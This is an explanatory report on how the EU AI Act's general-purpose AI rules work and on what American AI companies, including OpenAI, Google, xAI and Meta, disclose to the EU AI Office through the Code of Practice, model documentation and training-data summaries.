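# What American AI companies tell the EU AI Office about their most advanced models

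## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into many products. A company that develops such a model and offers it on the EU market, which the Act calls a provider, must keep records about the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

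Many of the best-known providers are American, but the Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. Chapter V is short and leaves many terms loosely defined. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply much of the missing detail. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

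### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not as an independent agency, according to the annotated copy of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The Office's powers over companies are therefore the Commission's, and the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington.

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but the AI Office does so for systems that a company builds on its own model (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*) and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that needs a company's model documentation for its own work can ask the AI Office to request it.

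Several bodies advise the AI Office, including the AI Board, on which member states sit. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a model that it thinks belongs in the stricter category. The panel had held its first meeting by the time *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* appeared in The Brussels Times. An Advisory Forum has commercial and non-commercial members. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office gave an update on its enforcement work at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026.

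### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model broadly, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. A company cannot easily check its model against that definition, so the Commission added a rule of thumb based on computing power. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, because it performs only one task.

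The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act limits this term to risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act itself presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold.

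A processor that carries out a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of one modern AI chip, would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such processors working together with no loss of speed would need about twelve days. The European Commission has estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions and has said that a handful of companies develop these models.

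Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. A company whose model exceeds it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the company carries the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

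A company's total must include the computing power used to generate private artificial training data, even data it later threw away. The company may leave out safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller model learned (a technique called distillation). A small model with a strong parent could therefore be very capable but stay under the threshold, and the Commission would then have to designate it.

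A company that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under *Article 52*, that period begins when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Because companies plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance, the guidelines call for an estimate before the main run begins and, if the estimate exceeds 10^25, a notification then. The company gives its figure to two significant digits and describes how it calculated it. With timely notices, the AI Office would know about some models months before the public does.

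### When a model is on the market

Many other duties depend on when a company places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. A company can do this through a download, a cloud service, a phone app, a chatbot on a website, or a programming interface that lets other firms' software use the model. An American model that reaches Europe inside another firm's product also counts as placed on the market, unless its developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. If the developer has done so, the firm that brought the product to Europe becomes the provider and takes over the duties.

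It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. They do not specify whether this includes a laboratory's use of an unreleased model to write much of the code for its commercial products, and call for a case-by-case assessment.

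The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that gives it its general abilities. Whatever the same company later develops from that run is legally still the same model, even if it has a new name. Documentation and risk assessment have to cover all these versions.

### What providers owe

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider must keep technical documentation of each model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also give a second set of information to firms that build products on the model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models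 are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

Models with systemic risk bring four more duties under Article 55, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts in plain language. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
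- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Only the duty to report incidents requires a company to send anything to the AI Office. The article also requires a company to assess the risks of its model, but it does not mention reporting the results, so the company could keep them to itself until somebody asked for them. The regular risk reports that the AI Office now expects come from the Code of Practice.

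### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary and turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, IAPP). Drafting began in September 2024 and overran its May 2025 deadline.

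The Code of Practice has three chapters, each with different authors. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form, the Model Documentation Form, for the technical facts that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it introduces two documents that the Act does not name. The Safety and Security Framework is a company's written policy for assessing and limiting systemic risk across its models. The Model Report is a confidential account of one model's risks and the company's reasons for releasing it.

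The law's duties bind every company, and following the voluntary Code is one accepted way for a company to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have both confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, breaks no law, but it must prove its compliance by other means and report those means to the AI Office. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less of what it does. A company may sign some chapters and not others, and it then loses the benefits of signing only for the chapters it left out.

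Signing the Code gives companies limited protection. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. But the Act grants a legal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised European standards, the technical norms that are due to replace the Code eventually. The Commission could also adopt a formal act to make the Code generally valid throughout the Union.

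Both sides of the debate criticized the final Code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, found it too prescriptive and broader than the Act. A group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the law, complained to the Commission about weaker risk provisions and the last-minute removal of elements on public transparency. That removal affects how much outsiders can learn, because the Code's most informative documents go only to the AI Office.

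### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies that were then training a model with systemic risk for release, or planning to, had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025, the first deadline in the system. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the duties. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission states that during that year the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about their risk practices.

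Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order that they be changed or withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The AI Office still prefers to start with a dialogue, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though it sent its first formal requests before the end of August. The firm also notes that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, did not change the August 2026 date.

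Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This exception covers an older model for its whole life, and the Commission counts later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore still fall under the 2027 date if the first product from its run was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell which run a product comes from. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out the date for each model and write down their reasoning.

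### The channels to the AI Office

Providers file their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what providers should file there: notifications, incident reports, Frameworks, Model Reports, and the explanations required of non-signatories. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. Of the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, only the training-data summary must be public.

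The Commission also receives some information without the provider's help. It has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on another company's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The table covers only information from the providers themselves.

| Channel | Basis | Who starts it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation on request | Act, Article 53 | The AI Office, by asking; until then the provider keeps the file | No |
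| Notification of a large model | Act, Article 52 | The provider, within two weeks | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code | The signatory | Not the filed copy; some companies publish a version of their own |
| Model Report | Code | The signatory, for each model | No |
| Serious-incident report | Act, Article 55 | The provider, without undue delay | No |
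| Formal request for information | Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Not the answers; the Commission may announce that it has sent requests |
| Direct testing of a model | Act, Article 92 | The Commission | No |

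## Which American firms signed the Code, and why Meta refused

Two of the channels to the AI Office, the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report, exist only because of the Code, so what the Office receives from a company depends partly on whether that company signed. Eight American companies have signed all three chapters: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta signed none of the chapters. This information comes from the European Commission's online list of signatories, as of 9 September 2026.

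About 26 companies were on the list of signatories when the Commission first published it on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The list shrank from 28 full signatories in April 2026 to 21 by September, when eight lesser-known companies were no longer on it and one had been added. The Commission gives no reason on the page, though signatories may withdraw at any time. The eight American companies named above were on both the April and the September lists.

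A company on the list does not necessarily send risk reports. The European Commission also lets companies sign the Safety and Security chapter if they have no model with systemic risk and do not plan to develop one. The list does not show which signatories have such a model. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to businesses, could therefore appear on the list with OpenAI without having to send the AI Office a Model Report.

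Meta is not the only American company missing from the Commission's list. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports training-data summaries from Adobe and Thinking Machines, which are not on the list either. Meta's absence matters more because the company claims its newest model matches ChatGPT and Claude.

### What a signature changes

To sign the Code, a senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, emails a completed form to the AI Office. The Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025 but set no deadline. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company that accepted the 2025 text could decline a later one.

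The French law firm UGGC Avocats summarises the Code's commitments in *AI Act* (2025). Under the Transparency chapter, a company keeps its technical documentation up to date, passes on the relevant information and protects its quality and integrity. Under the Copyright chapter, it agrees to copy protected works only where it may lawfully do so, respect rights holders' opt-outs, prevent its model from producing infringing content, and name a contact for complaints. Under the Safety and Security chapter, it writes a Framework, identifies systemic risks and works out scenarios in which they could cause harm. The Model Report to the AI Office also falls under this chapter.

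In return, the European Commission promised to be patient with signatories at first. The Code was only weeks old when the duties began to apply, and the Commission accepted that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, would take time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny. Bertuzzi also reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

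Only harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance, so UGGC Avocats overstate the benefit of signing the Code when they describe it that way. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

Signing also gives companies regular contact with the regulator. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed specific measures from the Safety and Security and Copyright chapters with the AI Office, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). At these meetings, companies can hear how officials interpret a loosely worded measure before they file anything under it.

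### The reservations of the companies that signed

A week before Meta refused, OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code. It regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google and Anthropic had not yet taken a public position, but both had signed by 1 August.

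Google reluctantly agreed to sign the Code. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he said the company was still concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

xAI was harsher when it followed a day later. It conceded that one portion of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The statement appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

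Google and xAI shared much of Meta's complaint, but Google still signed every chapter, so dislike of the rules does not by itself explain Meta's refusal. The companies seem to have disagreed about whether it was easier to comply with the rules by signing the Code or by staying out of it.

### What xAI must show by other means

xAI made the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Framework and the Model Reports. Like Meta, it did not commit to the Code's measures on transparency and copyright. The duties in Article 53 still apply to xAI, and the European Commission states that it must demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". It need not use the Code's form or follow the Code's copyright measures, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own documentation and copyright measures are good enough.

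Little of that explanation is public. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company gives 14 July 2026 as the date on which it placed the model on the EU market. Maynard reports that xAI also states there that it has not signed the Code, and that it honours opt-out signals directly instead. (An opt-out signal is a notice by which a rights holder refuses to let AI companies train on its material.)

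That statement seems to contradict the Commission's list, probably because the official template's question is specifically about a code with commitments on rights holders' opt-outs. Those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, which xAI did not sign.

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and this leaves a small legal puzzle. In its July summary the company gave its name as xAI LLC. By 12 August, in SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which covers the newer Grok 4.6, the name was SpacexAI LLC. The street address in Palo Alto and the representative in Estonia were the same. The Commission's list still said "xAI" in September.

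If the same legal entity has changed its name, its signature should still stand, but a new entity might have to sign for itself. Neither the summaries nor the Commission's list settles this.

### Meta's case against the Code

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also argued it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies. Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

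Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, but his point about scope has some basis in the texts. For example, the regular risk reports to the AI Office come from the Code, not the Act.

The argument's weakness is that no company has to accept the extra measures. Companies can show compliance by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

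Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to judge. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Act, whose vague terms bind Meta whether it signs or not. By refusing, Meta gave up the Commission's assurance that following a known set of measures is enough. But a signatory makes many detailed promises, and officials can question whether it has kept each one. A company with a large legal department may prefer to argue from the shorter text of the law.

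The Commission did not reopen the Code in response. It confirmed the text as an official compliance tool within two weeks of Kaplan's statement, and had already declined a request from Mistral and other European companies to postpone the Act by two years. Companies that refuse to sign must explain their own compliance measures and may face closer questioning. The Commission says it will typically need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model throughout its life.

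UGGC Avocats took this to mean that companies outside the Code would face stricter controls, and found it "regrettable in a way" that the Code was voluntary. The firm did not address whether Kaplan was right about the Code's scope.

### What Meta still owes, and what it has said since

Meta still has all its duties under the Act, from documentation to incident reports, despite refusing the Code. It has met at least the formal requirement to publish a training-data summary for Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI unit. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Meta answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the Code. In the section on how it respects opt-outs, Meta says only that its developer website has information about its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the internet. The summary contains very little about Meta's "other means" on copyright.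 Meta may have given the AI Office a fuller account in private, but neither Meta nor the Commission has published one.

The summary names an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, as the provider. The Commission can therefore address its demands to a company inside the EU, whereas for xAI it relies on the representative in Estonia.

In July 2026, Meta signed a different, similarly named EU code. Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that the company would join the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers identifying and labelling AI-generated media. He promised to work with the AI Office to keep that approach practical, and warned against adding regulatory complexity. The decision shows that Meta does not reject every voluntary code under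 the Act, but it does not commit the company to a Framework, a Model Report or any other document about the risks of its models.

### Whether Europeans can use the Muse models

These duties apply to models that Meta has placed on the EU market, but Meta's public statements make clear whether it has done so for only some of its models. Meta's summary for Muse Spark gives the date of placement as "4/8/26", which in the American order is 8 April 2026 and fits the week of the model's release.

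Linington (2026) reported on the technology site Notebookcheck at the time that the rollout was starting in the United States and would reach more countries in the following weeks. Selected partners could also use the model through a private preview. Meta may have had a European partner from the first day, or it may have entered the model's general release date. Either way, Meta treats Muse Spark as a model on the EU market.

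The position of the newer models is less clear:

- Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September 2026. Meta offers it to developers through a programming interface with "expanded global access", a phrase that does not reveal whether the EU is included.
- Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, together with a version named Muse Wonder Full. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the company presents them as its most capable models to date. Developers can reach Muse Wonder through the same interface and through Meta's coding tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.
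- The Muse app, an agent that shops, books travel and sends emails for its user, was available only in the United States and Canada on 8 October, as Ogouchi (2026), in *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*, reported. It reached the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, in late November, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

The underlying models can be on the EU market even though the app is not. If developers in the EU can use Muse Wonder through the programming interface, Meta has placed it on the market there. Meta previously restricted the use in the EU of its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It said that employees living in the EU could use these models in their work for an employer outside the EU.

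Constantin argues that Meta's duties for Muse Wonder depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta has not decided whether to do so. The open-source exemption requires a genuinely open licence and public weights, architecture and usage information. It does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) had pointed out a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If training Muse Wonder took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, publishing the weights would almost certainly not reduce Meta's duties.

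In that case Meta's main way to get an exemption would be to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. That would be awkward because Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has promoted Muse Wonder as equal to ChatGPT and Claude in coding and in financial and legal work. He published no benchmarks to support the claim. The exemption could matter more for a small model such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from a larger one and released with open weights.

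### What the AI Office gets from Meta

The table compares the duties and commitments of the three kinds of company for a closed model with systemic risk on the EU market. It does not show whether the AI Office has received the documents.

| | Signatory to all chapters | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request, in the Code's standard form | On request, in a form of its own | On request, in a form of its own |
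| Copyright policy | Follows the Code's measures | Its own measures | Its own measures |
| Training-data summary | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Notice of a model above the threshold | Must send | Must send | Must send |
| Safety and Security Framework | Must send | Must send | No commitment |
| Model Report | Must send for each model | Must send for each model | No commitment |
| Serious-incident report | Must send | Must send | Must send |
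| Explanation of alternative measures | Not needed | For transparency and copyright | For all its duties |

Meta differs most from the signatories in the routine reporting of risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have promised to send the AI Office their reasons for releasing a model with systemic risk. Meta has to explain how it complies with the law, but it has not promised a report on each model in a set format. Officials can demand the same facts from Meta, but they first have to know what to ask for, and then have to compare the answers with reports that follow a different structure.

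Neither Meta nor the Commission has published any gap analysis, notification or other explanation that Meta may have filed with the AI Office, so the public cannot tell how much the company has disclosed.

Meta's recent dealings with British regulators were more visible. On 24 November 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection authority, announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for the Muse app. That scheme comes from a privacy regulator and is no substitute for a Model Report. The Paypers reported that, two days before the announcement, Meta's chief AI officer had warned that humanity could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Meta has not publicly committed to sending the AI Office regular reports on that risk in its own models.

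## Model documentation and training-data summaries

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider, including Meta and xAI, to keep confidential technical documentation, which officials receive only on request, and to publish a summary of its training data. The Code's Transparency chapter covers the documentation, and the summary follows a separate template.

### A file that stays with the company

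Oliver and Bommasani (2025), who led the working group on transparency, set out the documentation rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. By the time it places a model on the EU market, a signatory must have recorded everything listed in the Model Documentation Form. It may fill in the form or keep the same information in another format. Either way, the company keeps the file until the AI Office requests it. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's task at that time. That wording makes it hard for officials to routinely collect every company's completed form.

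National authorities have to go through the AI Office to get the documentation. They would typically want it when checking a high-risk product built on another company's model.

Under the Code, the AI Office sets a deadline in each request it sends. Signatories should give downstream providers, the companies that build on the model, the information meant for them without being asked. If a downstream provider asks for more because it needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory has 14 days to reply, except in exceptional circumstances. Signatories must also publish contact details for such requests. OpenAI does this on its help page *EU AI Act*, where customers can find an online form for requesting model documentation.

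The company must update the file when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model. It must keep older versions of the file for ten years after the model reaches the market. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed on the EU market on 3 September 2026, that period runs until September 2036. Officials who investigate an accident years later could therefore ask what the company had written at release. The chapter leaves quality control to the company and does not require an outside auditor to check the entries.

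It is not publicly known whether any American company has given the AI Office a completed form.

### What the form contains

The *Model Documentation Form* has a column of boxes for each of the three recipients. The table groups its main fields.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name, first release date and EU release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
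| Earlier models that the company modified to make this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No |
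| Types and origin of data, and how the company cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Length of training | Days, and days of chip use | A range | No |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
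| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Computing power needed to run the model | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

The recommended length for the architecture entry is 20 words, enough to name the type of model but little else. For the training process, the company has a recommended 400 words to describe the main stages, its assumptions and what it trained the model to do well, and another 200 to explain why it made its key choices.

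The company ticks boxes to show whether the data came from web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data or other sources. In a separate entry, it describes how it obtained and selected the data, including which models it used to generate synthetic data. It must also explain how it acquired the rights to any third-party data, unless the public summary already does so.

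A company may write "N/A" in the energy field if it cannot estimate its consumption because a chip or cloud supplier has withheld critical information, but it must identify what is missing. To report the computation needed to run the model, the company chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and states how much computation the task took and on which hardware.

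### An example: training compute

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The training run uses 700,000 chip-days of 86,400 seconds each, so the total is 700,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14, or about 2.42 × 10^25 operations.

In the version for the AI Office, the company would report 2.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, 70 days of training and 7 × 10^5 chip-days of hardware use. A national authority would see only 10^25 for compute and "1–3 months" for training time. Downstream providers would see neither.

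The precision of the reported training compute matters near the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. An entry of 2.4 × 10^25, given to two significant figures, places the total between 2.35 and 2.45 × 10^25, clearly above the threshold. An entry of just 10^25 could describe a model that barely crossed the threshold or one trained with several times as much compute.

The compute total may still be wrong, since companies can enter estimates on the form. But the company must describe its method, and an official can roughly check the total by dividing it by the reported chip-days. The result should be a plausible speed for that chip. If it exceeds the chip's maximum speed, at least one of the entries must be wrong.

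A company whose model crosses the threshold must already give the Commission this number, to the same precision, in its notification. For those models, the form mainly lets officials compare the estimate made before training with the final total. The form adds more for models below the threshold, for which the AI Office would otherwise have no figure.

### The public summary

The AI Office published the template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents it as a "common minimal baseline". According to *AI View* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to alignment, and companies must update it at least every six months.

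The template has three parts: general information about the model, a list of data sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. Companies give the amount of data in one of three bands, which for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact quantities in its own blueprint for the template, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the AI Office for settling for such broad ranges.

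OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed template can reveal. The company ticked the highest band for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, it ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No", and described "broad partnerships" without naming a partner.

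The template also calls for the most relevant domain names that the company's crawler visited. OpenAI instead listed types of sites, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It gave the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and did not explain why this period began before OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

Other answers are more informative. OpenAI said that it used ChatGPT and Codex conversations for training, subject to users' privacy settings. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised internal and third-party models that it did not name.

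### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish summaries took effect. It did not publish a summary using the template. In the system card, it wrote only that it had trained the models on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. By 15 September, Uuk was reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* on concerns about whether GPT-5 complied with the Act.

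Google did much the same when it launched Gemini 3 in November. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compared the companies' short passages with the template and concluded that they fell far short of the required detail. The think tank suspected that each company was waiting for a competitor to publish first, since the Commission could not punish anyone until August 2026. It also suggested that companies did not want to show that they all train on essentially the same public material. The summaries published since then do not test that idea, because comparing them would require lists of domain names.

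The delay continued into 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March. They assessed five from other developers and judged that all but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, met the Act's standard. They argued that if small open-source teams could meet it, large laboratories could too. Open-source developers have less to hide, as many already publish their data, but their summaries show that the template is workable.

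OpenAI's first summaries are dated just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are marked version 1. GPT-5.2 had been on the market for months by then.

OpenAI states that its training-data summary applies to GPT-5.2 and subsequent releases, so it does not cover GPT-5. It also states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model. If GPT-5 counts as a new model, OpenAI had to publish a summary for it on the day of release. If GPT-5 came from the same pre-training run as a model on the market before 2 August 2025, OpenAI has until 2 August 2027. The Commission has not published a finding on which is the case.

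### Which American companies have published summaries

The most complete public record is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. As of 2 December 2026, the researchers had found 80 summaries worldwide and could find none for 46 models that they believed needed one. The table shows the ten American companies that signed all or part of the Code or publicly refused to.

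| Company | Summaries found | Models covered include | Models listed as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | Phi family, MAI Thinking 1, MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 1: VITRA |
| Anthropic | 9 | Claude Opus 4.7 to 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 6, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra | 4: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-OSS, Sora 2 |
| Meta | 3 | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | None |
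| Google | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | 14, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Veo 3.1 |
| xAI | 2 | Grok 4.5, Grok Voice Think Fast | None |
| Amazon | 1 | Nova 2 Lite | 1: Nova 2 Sonic |
| IBM | 0 | None | 4, all from the Granite family |
| WRITER | 0 | None | 2: Palmyra X5 and X6 |
| ServiceNow | 0 | None | 1: Apriel 1.5 |

The eight American companies that signed all three chapters account for 33 of the 46 missing summaries. Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Transparency chapter, account for none. They may still not have published every required summary, since they have fewer models on the tracker and Meta's newest, Muse Wonder, is on neither list. Even so, signing is a poor guide to whether a company has published its summaries.

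AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of them may have been published. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that summaries were very hard to find. OpenAI's were on a general help page, away from its model documentation. Google had published single documents for whole families of models, which might cover some of the 14 on the list.

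The gap in the GPT-5.6 family is harder to interpret. The researchers concede that OpenAI may not need a second summary if it developed Sol from Luna. They still plan to treat the two as separate models because they consider both capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission's rule depends on whether the models share a pre-training run, and only OpenAI knows that for certain.

AIAL gave most of the summaries that exist from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The GPT-5.5 summary, for example, scored 67.59 per cent for transparency and 47.52 per cent for usefulness, mostly because OpenAI had answered in general terms where the template encourages detail. The French developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received top marks. The grades follow the researchers' own method and do not bind the AI Office.

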